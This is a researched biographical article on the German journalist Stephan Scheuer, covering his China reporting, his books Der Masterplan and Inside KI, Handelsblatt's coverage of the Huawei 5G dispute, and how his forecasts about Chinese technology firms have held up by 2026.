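# Stephan Scheuer: German journalist on China and technology

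## How did Stephan Scheuer train as a journalist and come to report from Beijing?

Stephan Scheuer is a German journalist who writes about technology companies and China. He leads the technology team of Handelsblatt, a German business daily based in Düsseldorf, and earlier reported for the paper from Beijing and San Francisco. His book *Der Masterplan* is about China's rise as a technology power. He also wrote *Inside KI*, a set of portraits of leading figures in artificial intelligence (KI in German), with his Handelsblatt colleague Larissa Holzki.

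One short text supplies most of the career: TECH Europe's *Stephan Scheuer*, a speaker biography for a technology conference. It starts from the present job and works backwards, through San Francisco and Beijing, to a journalist's training at dpa (Deutsche Presse-Agentur, Germany's largest news agency) and to university. If that order is chronological, Beijing came before San Francisco. None of the posts has a year attached, so the dates have to come from elsewhere:

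- April and October 2013: the Berlin daily taz ran three articles on China under Scheuer's byline.
- 1 September 2018: Herder, a publisher in Freiburg, brought out *Der Masterplan*, by the date in Herder Verlag's *The masterplan*, a listing for foreign publishers.
- 1 October 2019: a fellow from China began a stay at Handelsblatt in Düsseldorf with Scheuer as host, according to the Humboldt Foundation, which pays for such stays in Germany.
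- 2021 and 2024: the enlarged paperback of *Der Masterplan* appeared, then *Inside KI*.
- 26 May 2025: Scheuer was on the conference programme of TECH Europe (2025) as Handelsblatt's moderator for a discussion of AI agents and their use in business.

### Studies and training

Scheuer studied International Relations and Chinese Studies in Berlin, London and Beijing. TECH Europe does not name his universities, degrees or years of study, or match the subjects to the cities, so it is unclear how long he lived in Beijing as a student. Neither subject has much to do with technology or business, which he turned to later.

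Scheuer did his practical training at dpa. It was presumably a *Volontariat*, a paid newsroom traineeship of up to two years that is the usual way into journalism in Germany.

As a news agency, dpa sells its reports to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which run them whole, shorten them or use them as source material. Its correspondent therefore covers whatever a client may want from the country that day, whether an epidemic or a curiosity for the back page. A correspondent for a business daily writes for a single readership, much of it managers and investors, and can leave the epidemic to the agencies and spend the week on one company.

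### Reporting on China in 2013

The three articles in taz cover the range of subjects one would expect from agency work. On 8 April 2013 Scheuer reported another death from bird flu. China had culled thousands of birds, possibly to little effect, since the World Health Organization was warning that the H7N9 virus could spread undetected. On 17 October he wrote about the Chinese government and the internet, and four days later about Kangfuxin, a medicine that Chinese drug companies make from cockroaches.

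The cockroach story also appeared in English, as *Rearing cockroaches is a thriving business in China*, in the Qatari newspaper Gulf Times. Scheuer describes the breeder Zhang Jianjun standing in a dark room in Jiangsu province while the insects run across the floor, walls and ceiling. Much of the article is about the business. Zhang's farm covers 400 square metres, and he sells his stock for 55 yuan a pound, then about nine dollars. Four companies had held licences to sell Kangfuxin since 2010. Breeders were producing around 1,000 tonnes of cockroaches a year against an estimated demand of 3,000, and friends of Zhang's wanted to enter the trade. The medical reporting is thinner. The evidence that the treatments work comes from a professor in Nanjing who refers to experts' testimonials, and the article includes no sceptics.

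Gulf Times credits the text to dpa. The taz article was very probably the German version of the same agency report, since it has the same author, covers the same drug, and also reports that business is booming and the breeders earn well. The other two articles have no such match. Both probably came from dpa too, because a report on the latest bird flu death is typical agency material and the internet article appeared in the same week as the cockroach article. However, Scheuer could have written either one for taz directly.

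The credit in Gulf Times shows that Scheuer reported on China for dpa, whereas TECH Europe mentions the agency only as the place where he trained. The credit does not show where he lived, and the English article has no dateline, the line at the head of an agency report that gives the place of writing. Even his visit to the farm is slightly uncertain, because the photograph is Zhang's own. A dpa posting to Beijing would be the obvious explanation for three Chinese stories in under seven months, two of them in one week, but it is unconfirmed.

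### An early theme

Of the three articles, the one from 17 October 2013 points most clearly towards his later work. Its headline in taz translates roughly as "Well connected to secure power". According to the summary beneath it, China's leaders respond to the internet with censorship, while millions of analysts search it for information for the government.

A news item probably prompted the article. Twelve days earlier, AFP's *Two million monitoring Internet in China* (2013) had relayed a Beijing News report that two million people were monitoring internet use, many of them simply by running keyword searches over the tens of millions of messages posted every day. AFP called this a rare glimpse of a secret operation. Scheuer's "millions of analysts" fits that figure well, and other correspondents had access to the same material, so the article doesn't prove that he specialised in technology.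 It does connect two subjects that people often discuss separately, how a state keeps information from its citizens and how it collects information about them.

Five years later, Scheuer (2018) returned to the same two subjects in *Der Masterplan*. He describes the Great Firewall, the Chinese state's system for filtering the internet and blocking foreign sites, and the state's ambition to record what people do online and build a profile of every citizen and company. The chapter on the state, whose title translates as "Big Brother meets Big Data", is about thirty pages long, longer than any of the book's five chapters on particular industries.

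But by the time of the book, Scheuer's account of the Chinese state's control of the internet had come to include companies. The 2013 summary describes censorship only as a means of serving political power, while the book adds that the firewall has an economic use because it gives Chinese firms a sheltered home market. In 2013, surveillance was the work of a vast number of analysts. By 2018, Scheuer was describing a government that also relied on the expertise of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the country's three big internet companies. Baidu was already helping to build the platform for a planned national rating of citizens and businesses.

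### Beijing for Handelsblatt

At some point Scheuer moved from dpa to Handelsblatt and became its China correspondent in Beijing. TECH Europe doesn't give the years he started or left. If all three 2013 articles were written for dpa, he moved after October of that year.

The first full chapter of *Der Masterplan* opens in Beijing on the day Xi Jinping presents the new party leadership, which the enlarged edition, Scheuer (2021), dates to October 2017. Scheuer describes driving bans and shuttered factories around the capital, then the hall, with its long red carpet, a painting of the Great Wall and about a hundred selected journalists in front of the stage. Xi comes in, ignores the camera flashes and clears his throat before speaking. The scene reads like an eyewitness account, but Scheuer never writes "I" or places himself among the journalists, and Chinese television broadcasts the event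 live, so a viewer could have noted much of the same detail. The passage makes it plausible that he was working in Beijing in the autumn of 2017, but does not establish it.

Scheuer's change of subject is easier to trace than his move. Only one of the three articles from 2013 dealt with the internet, and neither its headline nor its summary mentioned a company. His book about Chinese technology firms converts yuan into euros at the April 2018 exchange rate, so he was well into the book by then. He therefore turned to technology firms sometime in those four and a half years.

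It is less certain why Scheuer came to specialize in China's internet companies. The simplest explanation is his new employer, since a business daily needs its China correspondent to cover companies, and by then the most striking ones in China were internet companies. His existing interest in control of the internet could also have led him to them without a change of job. In the preface he says he wrote the book because Germany and Europe had not yet grasped how far Chinese companies had come, but he does not explain how he came to the subject. Both the job and his earlier interest may have played a part, and the 2013 articles and the book are too far apart to show which mattered more. His Handelsblatt reporting from Beijing could help settle the question. If he was already writing mostly about Alibaba and Tencent in his first months there, the job probably led him to specialize. A slow shift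 away from general economic news would suggest that his interest developed while he was in China.

Scheuer's Beijing posting had probably ended by the autumn of 2019. That October, he began hosting a visitor on the German Chancellor Fellowship, a programme for prospective leaders, and the Humboldt Foundation lists his host address at the Handelsblatt Media Group in Düsseldorf. The address doesn't quite prove where he worked, but it would have been odd to host a visitor in Düsseldorf while working in Beijing. The visitor's research fields included Chinese foreign direct investment, company takeovers and technological know-how, which were close to Scheuer's own subject by then.

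## What does Scheuer's book on China's technology sector argue, and how has it held up?

The argument of *Der Masterplan* is less sensational than its subtitle, which translates as "China's path to high-tech world domination". In the preface, Scheuer claims that Chinese manufacturers learned their trade by assembling other companies' products, and that some Chinese firms have since overtaken their foreign rivals. The Chinese state helped these firms, partly by keeping those rivals out, and now wants the Chinese firms' data and expertise so that it can watch its citizens. He concludes that Europe has not yet understood any of this.

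### From contract manufacturer to competitor

Scheuer begins with electronics his readers own. Almost every smartphone on sale in Germany came from a Chinese factory, as did eight in ten computers and well over half of all televisions. Buyers rarely noticed, because the devices had Apple, Samsung or Dell logos. Chinese entrepreneurs learned from this work how to develop good products, then began to sell under their own names.

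Scheuer's main evidence that Chinese companies had reached Europe is a count of applications to the European Patent Office. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, filed 2,398 in 2017, more than any other company, including Siemens, which filed 2,220. Scheuer reads the applications as an early sign of which markets Chinese companies mean to enter. That is reasonable, since a company has little reason to pay for protection where it doesn't expect to do business. But he uses "application" and "patent" interchangeably, though an application is not yet a patent. He then claims that China's internet companies in particular have better products than anyone else in the world. Huawei is not an internet company, so its applications don't support that claim.

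Mobile payment is much better evidence. China's state-owned banks were sluggish, and Ant Financial, a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba, built a digital financial system alongside them. People could pay by phone for an online order, a snack from a stall or a doctor's bill, and many in the big cities had stopped carrying a wallet. Once payment was easy, other services could build on it. Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, had about a billion users, who could also use it to order a taxi, book a doctor's appointment or pay their taxes. Tencent's founder Pony Ma had at first taken his ideas from abroad, but by 2018, Scheuer writes, Facebook and PayPal were trying to copy Tencent.

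He explains this success mainly by competition. More than 1.4 billion people are struggling to get ahead, new firms appear almost daily, most fail, and the few survivors apply what worked in China to other countries. This fits oddly with the idea of a master plan. After the scene at Xi Jinping's party congress, the chapter of that name turns to foreign policy: the end of Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide one's strength and wait, a new development bank that Germany joined against American wishes, and above all the "new Silk Road", a project to link Asia and Europe. Xi clearly has a plan here, but it may not have produced WeChat or Alibaba. In the preface, Scheuer himself credits the founders with the ideas and the state with favourable conditions.

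The next five chapters cover the trade, communication, finance, transport and manufacturing industries. Finance gets the most space, in keeping with the preface's emphasis on mobile payment. The book then covers the state and the expansion abroad, and closes with a chapter called "Europe's missing answer".

### What the state gives and what it wants back

The state contributed infrastructure and a sheltered home market. According to Scheuer, it extended fast mobile internet even to remote regions, and China became the world's largest online economy, with more than 700 million internet users. The Great Firewall shelters the home market by blocking Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and the authorities deliberately slow down other foreign sites.

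Google, eBay and Uber all gave up on China after some years. Scheuer's explanation is that their Chinese rivals had products that suited Chinese customers better, and that the foreign companies felt the authorities put them at a disadvantage. He doesn't say which mattered more. If it was the products, the Chinese companies should do well abroad too, but if it was protection, their success at home is a poor guide to how they would do in Europe. Protection explains their success in mobile payment least well, because American and European companies had struggled with it in their own markets, where the Great Firewall played no part.

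In return, the companies have to submit to the Party. Scheuer describes police who want access to as many cameras as possible, including those in department stores and on private buildings, and who are working on ways to identify people by voice. Alibaba and Tencent had licences to test their own rating systems, and the state hoped to pick the most efficient methods from them. He adds that repression is not the only aim, since Beijing also wants the data to protect the environment and prevent traffic jams. But much of the data that worries him comes from the conveniences he admires earlier in the preface.

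### Reception

*Der Masterplan* had plenty of competition. *Weltmacht und Menetekel* (Martin, 2019), a review essay in the foreign policy journal *Internationale Politik*, discusses three other books on China published in German in 2018 and does not mention Scheuer. They were by Kerry Brown, a British sinologist and former diplomat, Frank Sieren, a business journalist who lives in China, and Kai Strittmatter, China correspondent of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. No other review of Scheuer's book has come to light, and no interview about it, though a trade book from an established publisher very likely had a few. Herder published an enlarged paperback, which suggests that the first edition sold reasonably well.

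Martin's essay contrasts Sieren, who admires China's rise and enjoys challenging Western complacency, with Strittmatter, who describes a digital dictatorship. Scheuer's preface has elements of both. Martin also complains that Brown and Sieren write about "the Chinese" as if they were one person. A milder version of this criticism could be made of Scheuer, who describes 1.4 billion people all racing to the top. Martin finds a worse fault in Sieren's claim that the Chinese must decide for themselves what they let their state get away with, and asks who has ever consulted them. Scheuer avoids this fault by treating surveillance as something the Party does to people, without claiming that they chose it.

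### The 2021 edition

In the paperback's preface, dated November 2020, Scheuer writes that he has updated figures and facts throughout. The original preface, which he reprinted after the new one, is mixed evidence of how thorough the updates were.

| | 2018 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's European patent applications | 2,398 | 3,524 |
| Siemens's European patent applications | 2,220 | 2,619 |
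| Internet users in China | over 700 million | over 800 million |
| Jack Ma's target for customers | two trillion | two billion |
| People under a travel ban | almost 8 million | almost 8 million |
| China's annual exports | over $2.3 trillion | over $2.3 trillion |

Huawei's patent applications rose by 47 per cent between 2017 and 2019. Siemens also filed more than before but dropped to fifth place, behind Huawei, Samsung, LG and the American conglomerate United Technologies. Siemens had been first in 2018, so the order at the top can change from one year to the next. Chinese applications in Europe had grown sixfold since 2010, a figure new in the paperback and better evidence of a trend.

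The most striking correction is to Jack Ma's target. In the first edition, Scheuer wrote that the founder of Alibaba wanted to serve two trillion customers within twenty years, more than 250 times the world's population. He added that this was a two with twelve zeros, so it was not a typing error. The mistake probably came from translating the English "billion", which is *Milliarde* in German, as *Billion*, which means trillion. The paperback corrects the figure to two *Milliarden*, with nine zeros.

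Both editions also misstate the exchange rate for the yuan as 1.29 cents, when a yuan was worth nearly 13 euro cents. Scheuer or his publisher changed only the date of the rate for the paperback. The passage on 5G, the fast mobile phone standard, is out of date. It still describes Beijing as preparing to introduce 5G across the country, a few pages after the new preface mentions a Chinese company selling cheap 5G phones in Europe.

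The larger changes concern Huawei. Scheuer added a chapter on the company's rise and its connection to the Chinese state, titled "Telecommunications: basis for the digital economy", and placed it before the other industries. This corrected an imbalance in the first edition, which used Huawei as its opening evidence but gave it no chapter.

The tone of the new preface is also darker. In 2018, the main danger was that Germany would fall behind. By the end of 2020, American and German security agencies were warning that Huawei's 5G equipment could let China spy on or sabotage mobile networks, which the company denied. Scheuer saw a risk that two technology worlds would emerge, one shaped by American companies such as Google and Apple, the other by Chinese ones such as Huawei and Alibaba. Europe had no plan for dealing with this split. Other Chinese companies had expanded quietly. His two examples,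 the phone makers Xiaomi and Vivo, had both opened offices in Düsseldorf, where Handelsblatt is based.

### The points system

Scheuer's boldest forecast in the first edition concerns the social credit system, a set of government schemes that record and sanction the conduct of companies and citizens. He wrote that a nationwide points system was due in 2020 and would reward those who obeyed the law and were loyal to the Party, and punish the rest as "trust-breakers".

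Many people believed this at the time. An article in the German political monthly *Blätter* made much the same forecast, that every Chinese citizen and company would have a central points account in about two years. The date probably comes from a Chinese government planning outline for 2014 to 2020, but the outline dealt with setting up a framework, and the end of the planning period did not mean that everyone would have a score. Solid information was also scarce. *China's Social Credit Score* (Klabisch, 2018) described journalists and academics searching for the "few known facts" about the system. *Central Planning, Local Experiments*, an early study by Ohlberg, Lang and Ahmed for the Berlin China research institute MERICS, called the system a wide-reaching project to monitor and rate citizens and companies, but its title already referred to the local side of the project.

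In the paperback, Scheuer changed the beginning of the sentence but left the end nearly as it was, so it now reads, roughly, "Since the year 2020 a points system will be introduced nationwide". The German is just as ungrammatical. A reader in 2021 could not tell from the sentence whether the system existed, and Scheuer had evidently not reconsidered the claim.

Later research has cast doubt on the idea of one points system for the whole country. Brussee (2024), in *Social Credit*, examines the gap between the system's reputation and its practice. His publisher's summary describes "fragmented implementation" and a messy initiative that confuses even China's government. Research of this kind has also become harder. Ting Luo, who began fieldwork for a study of digital governance in China in 2015, said in Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* that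 it would be much more difficult to ask the same questions today.

Still, the forecast was more wrong about the method of coercion than about the coercion itself. Scheuer reported in 2018 that almost eight million people could no longer fly or use high-speed trains because of unpaid loans, criminal offences or loud criticism of the government. By his own account, the points system was still two years away. The state evidently needed only a list of names to punish people, and a reader who worried about the score could easily miss that the sanctions were already in force.

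### Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026

In both editions, Scheuer calls Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent (BAT) the decisive drivers of innovation in China. Artificial intelligence is a hard test of this claim, partly because he writes that Robin Li, the founder of the search engine company Baidu, had set out to build the world's leading AI company.

By late 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, a start-up that was not on Scheuer's list. Moonshot was founded in 2023, after both editions of the book. Kimi is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the numbers that training produced, so others can run it on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far such models were behind the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each model's score on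 an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Scheuer's broader claim that Chinese companies would overtake Western ones in some fields holds up rather well on this evidence, but his list of companies does not.

Moonshot is not the only exception. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), included a timeline of 18 key open-weight releases since 2023. Eleven are Chinese, and only one of those, Alibaba's Qwen3, comes from a BAT company. The others are by Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Scheuer also mentioned a second group of newer companies, including Xiaomi, which he introduced as a hardware maker. In October 2026, Xiaomi had a language model strong enough for Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, to list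 it among the rivals that Kimi had just overtaken.

Rankings of open-weight models leave out any model that a company keeps to itself, so they could understate what the big three can do. Alibaba and Tencent look stronger when measured by number of users. The most popular AI app in China in September 2026 was Doubao, with 419 million monthly users, according to *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). Its owner, ByteDance, is not a BAT company either. Alibaba's app came second, DeepSeek's third and Tencent's fourth. Baidu's AI assistant for office work was tenth.

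The book has aged worst on Baidu. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Baidu (2026) still described itself as "a leading AI company", and by revenue it has become an AI company. AI brought in 13.2 billion yuan, or 53 per cent of sales outside its video subsidiary iQiyi, according to 凤凰网. But 8.2 billion of that came from cloud infrastructure, which largely means renting out computing power. Revenue from AI applications did not grow, and advertising, the old core of the business, fell by 22 per cent in a year. The day after the results, the shares hit a record low in Hong Kong.

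Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) says Baidu was "once considered" a technology titan alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Li warned that week that AI could become a bubble if it failed to raise companies' revenue or profit, according to EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026). The self-driving cars that Scheuer also mentioned have done better. Baidu's driverless vehicles had covered more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October.

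The paperback may contain an early hint of this decline. In the new preface, Scheuer names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi as companies that shape the Chinese technology world, but leaves out Baidu. This is weak evidence, since the four are only examples and the old passage on BAT follows unchanged a few pages later.

Scheuer was writing about technology in general in 2018, so it would be unfair to expect his list to fit the AI industry of 2026. He also reported Li's ambition without predicting that Li would achieve it. His account of competition has lasted better than the label BAT. Founders in this market start companies almost every day and most of those companies fail, so the three leaders of 2018 were unlikely to remain the only important ones.

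The fear of two separate technology worlds also needs some qualification, since Americans and Europeans can download the Chinese AI model Kimi and run it themselves. Network equipment is different, because a government can keep a supplier out of its mobile networks far more easily than it can stop people from copying a file.

### Europe's missing answer

Scheuer's complaint about Europe has held up best, at least for Germany. In *Germany*, a chapter in a report on China by European research institutes, Wessling and Bartsch (2026) describe Germany as being in an "existential crisis" after decades of lucrative technology cooperation. China has been catching up in fields where Germany used to lead, and German politicians and companies increasingly disagree over what to do.

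The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion. Its report, quoted in the news article *Germany urged to stop admiring Beijing*, said German leaders had "struggled to see the problem clearly". It warned of a second "China shock", a wave of Chinese exports that threatens industry elsewhere, and described a Chinese programme aimed at the specialised medium-sized suppliers on which German industry depends. According to a summary of its argument in The Diplomat's *The EU's new economic security tools and China's countermeasure calculus* (2026), more than 400,000 German jobs are at risk.

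These worries are mostly about factories, whereas the Chinese successes Scheuer covers most in his preface are in shopping, payment and messaging. None of the BAT companies is central to the German debate of 2026. His chapters on cars and manufacturing, "The new car nation" and "Innovation on the assembly line", are the closest to that debate.

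## What has Scheuer covered since leaving Beijing?

Since leaving Beijing, Scheuer has mainly covered telecoms, artificial intelligence and the big technology companies, first from Düsseldorf, then San Francisco, then Düsseldorf again.

### The later posts

Only Scheuer's first period in Düsseldorf can be dated even roughly. The Humboldt Foundation lists him as host of the Chinese fellow at Handelsblatt from October 2019. These fellowships normally last a year and the host advises on the fellow's project, so he probably stayed in the city until the autumn of 2020. The new preface to *Der Masterplan*, dated November 2020, includes two examples from Düsseldorf, which is consistent with this.

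Scheuer was Silicon Valley correspondent in San Francisco, most likely right after Beijing. If so, he started there in late 2020 at the earliest. He had left by the time his TECH Europe biography was written, since it says he reports "today" from Düsseldorf. The biography lists *Inside KI*, so it dates from 2024 or later. There is no good way to date the posting more precisely. No articles from it have turned up, though he may have gathered some of the material for *Inside KI* there.

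It is unconfirmed whether Scheuer still leads the technology team in late 2026. His latest known byline, from 2 April 2026, shows he was still writing for the paper then but doesn't give his job title. His exact role is also a little unclear. His title is "Team Lead Technology", while *Thomas Jahn*, a colleague's biography on the same conference site, gives Jahn's as "Co-Head of Technology". Scheuer may be the other co-head, or he may lead a team within the same department.

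Jahn and his team cover software, chips, AI, start-ups and space, while Scheuer concentrates on the strategies of global technology companies, the telecoms sector and the politics of digitalisation. A story about a Chinese chip or language model would therefore go more naturally to Jahn, and one about Huawei's network equipment would go to Scheuer.

TECH Europe also credits Scheuer with several journalism awards and names two, the German Business Film Prize and the Heinrich Heine Journalism Award. It gives no years or winning works, and no confirmation from either awarding body was found. The film prize is more surprising, since all his other known work is in print. Presumably he contributed to a film or a video series, perhaps as part of a team.

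### Telecoms and the dispute over Huawei

Telecoms reporters usually cover dry subjects, such as how many customers each mobile operator has, what it pays for radio frequencies and how fast it puts up masts. The beat became political in 2018 because of Huawei, one of a handful of companies that supply equipment to Germany's three established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica (which trades as O2). Australia excluded Chinese companies from its 5G networks that summer, other countries followed, and Germany began a debate about Huawei that is still unresolved.

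No news article on Huawei with Scheuer's byline has turned up, though he was better prepared to cover this argument than most German reporters. He had studied China and worked there, he wrote a chapter on Huawei for the paperback of *Der Masterplan*, and Huawei has its German headquarters in Düsseldorf.

Handelsblatt covered the dispute closely, with several reporters. Rühlig (2025), in *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe revisited*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, singles out Dana Heide of Handelsblatt for regularly questioning government policy. He cites another Handelsblatt report under its first author's name and "et al.", so Scheuer could be one of the unnamed co-authors. Scheuer's part in the newspaper's Huawei reporting is unknown, so the findings below are credited to Handelsblatt rather than to him.

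The most serious allegation came in January 2020, when Handelsblatt reported that the German government had evidence of Huawei cooperating with Chinese intelligence. Huawei called the allegations old and unfounded, and said it had never compromised the security of its customers' networks and data and never would (Reuters, *Huawei denies German report it colluded with Chinese intelligence*, 2020). Huawei could be expected to deny the report whether or not it was right, but five years later Rühlig still wrote that there was no proof that the company had built in back doors on purpose or that China had exploited flaws in its equipment. Independent testers had found security problems that Huawei was slow to fix, but that is a less serious charge than cooperating with Chinese intelligence.

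Three other reports concerned Deutsche Telekom, the largest operator:

- In 2020, Handelsblatt described what a ban on Huawei would mean for Telekom. Removing the equipment would take up to five years and cost at least three billion euros, according to a paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that cites the article. The headline spoke of an "Armageddon scenario".
- In July 2020, the paper reported that Telekom had asked Huawei for a technological edge over its German competitors in 5G. Telekom denied any special dependency. Huawei would not discuss details but said it had never hidden the close relationship, according to Reuters' *Deutsche Telekom intensifies partnership with Huawei* (2020).
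- In March 2023, it published details of a contract from 2019, which it had obtained. Huawei was to supply parts containing American components before US sanctions could stop it, and Telekom would store them for later, as Table.Media's *Accusation* (2023) summarised the report. Rühlig adds that some of the spare parts were to stay in Huawei's own European warehouses.

The last of these is the most revealing because it shows that Telekom was already stockpiling Huawei equipment in 2019 in case politics cut off its supply. The German state, which owns about 30 per cent of Telekom, was still deciding whether that equipment was safe.

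The "Armageddon" estimate calls for more caution, because Telekom had an obvious interest in making a ban look expensive. Rühlig points out that its American subsidiary built a 5G network without any Huawei technology, and that several EU countries sharply reduced their use of Chinese equipment within two years. He concedes that these countries did so while building 5G, when they had to replace equipment anyway. Germany had not switched at that stage, so a late ban could well cost more there.

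The case against Huawei does not depend on finding a back door, because a mobile network needs regular maintenance, usually from the company that built it, and a government with power over that company could threaten to withhold that maintenance. China's intelligence law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work. Huawei answers that it is not a state company and belongs almost entirely to its employees. Rühlig is unconvinced, because the employees choose their representatives from a list of candidates and outsiders cannot see how that list is drawn up. Scheuer had already made this argument in *Der Masterplan* about China's technology companies in general.

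Germany reached a settlement in July 2024. According to terms published by Deutsche Telekom, the operators must remove Chinese components from the core network, the central part that routes calls and data, by 2026, and replace the Chinese software that controls and configures the antenna network by 2029. Telekom added that its core network was already free of Chinese suppliers. Partly for that reason, Rühlig calls the agreement largely symbolic. The antennas could stay, and he expected the Chinese share of the radio network to remain at around 60 per cent until at least 2028.

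In November 2026, Handelsblatt reported that the Federal Network Agency wants to class every function of a 5G base station, the antennas and other radio equipment on masts and roofs, as critical. The interior ministry could then ban particular manufacturers' equipment there. According to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), all the operators consider this disproportionate, and Huawei objects to a blanket classification. A ban would go much further than the 2024 agreement, partly because one supplier's components do not always work with another's, as Semlali notes in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux* (2026). The operators might have to replace whole stations with equipment from Nokia, Ericsson or Samsung. The government has not yet decided.

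### *Inside KI*

In his second book, *Inside KI* (Holzki and Scheuer, 2024), Scheuer moved from companies in China to the people behind artificial intelligence. In the subtitle, he and Holzki promise to show how AI "and its pioneers" are revolutionising life and work. Herder published both this book and *Der Masterplan*.

The book's description on LoveReading, a British book site, starts in 2023, when AI began to write and speak like a person. It compares the coming change to the invention of the internet and promises portraits of the leading figures in Silicon Valley and Europe, and advice on how to respond. A slogan above it translates roughly as "Why AI has no clue and can still do everything". The description doesn't name any of the people portrayed, and TECH Europe adds only that the book covers their visions, motivations and networks.

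The description's only real argument about risk and control is that people can steer the AI revolution in their own interest only if they understand both the technology and its pioneers. This is a good reason to write a book of portraits, since a small number of people made many of the decisions that shaped AI. It explains less well how people could control AI. A reader may understand exactly what the head of an AI company wants and still have no way to stop him. That takes laws, regulators or competitors, and the description mentions none of these, nor any particular danger. The advice in the book itself may be more specific.

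Scheuer also emphasized individuals in *Der Masterplan*, where he gave founders much of the credit. In both books, he tells Germans about powerful technology that is largely being developed elsewhere and asks what they should do about it. But Europe, which had a "missing answer" in the first book, has some of the leading figures in the second.

Herder's description of *Inside KI* does not mention China. The book may therefore say little about the country, but a few sentences of sales copy could easily leave out a chapter on Chinese AI. It is safer to conclude only that Herder did not sell the book as one about China, although one of its authors had been a correspondent there.

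It is not known how Scheuer and Holzki divided the work. Holzki came to Handelsblatt in 2019 from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and reported on start-ups and the defence industry, according to her conference biography, *Larissa Holzki*. She now heads the paper's AI team, which was set up in 2023 to work across departments. Scheuer may have written most of the chapters on Americans, since he had been in San Francisco, and Holzki most of those on Europeans, since she knew the start-ups, but they may just as well have written every chapter together.

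Handelsblatt has a separate AI team under Scheuer's co-author, and Jahn's technology reporters also cover AI. If Scheuer has written less about AI models since the book, that may be because colleagues are responsible for covering them.

### Articles of 2025 and 2026

Two recent articles carry Scheuer's byline, and neither is mainly about China. On 5 March 2026 he wrote about Google's AI glasses, which the company was showing as prototypes at the Mobile World Congress, a major telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Handelsblatt had tried out a pair. Google began selling an earlier headset, Google Glass, to early users in 2013. It had a small display and a camera. Many people disliked the idea that a stranger's glasses might be filming them, and it never became a mass product. The summary of Scheuer's article describes the new glasses as a second attempt but doesn't cover how well they worked.

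Scheuer was one of seven journalists, including Jahn, who used previously secret court files for the 2 April article on how social media companies draw in young people and mislead the public. The same day, Jahn published an interview with Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021. Haugen thought new court rulings could cost Meta and other companies a trillion dollars, though she considered social media good in itself.

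Seven people are credited on the investigation, so it is impossible to tell what Scheuer contributed. Its summary names no companies, so it is also unclear whether the investigation covered TikTok, the video app developed by China's ByteDance. If it did, the article would have a connection to China, but it would be about what apps do to teenagers rather than about China's rise.

No article by Scheuer from 2025 or 2026 on Chinese AI, chips or the rivalry between the United States and China has turned up, though Handelsblatt was covering these subjects. In November 2025 Joachim Hofer wrote about companies, some of them Chinese, that were trying to break Nvidia's hold on the AI chip market. Two weeks later Sabine Gusbeth reported from a visit to a Chinese electric car maker that also has plans for robotaxis, flying cars and robots. Scheuer wrote about Chinese companies with similarly broad ambitions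 in *Der Masterplan*.

These are a few articles from a daily paper, and Scheuer may well have written others on China in the same months. Team leaders also spend part of the week working on other people's articles, for which they get no byline.

No recent column or commentary by him has turned up either. The glasses article was a product test, and the April article was an investigation. At the TECH Europe conference in May 2025 he was the moderator, a role that involves asking others for their opinions. His latest known statement of his own views on China is therefore the November 2020 preface to *Der Masterplan*.
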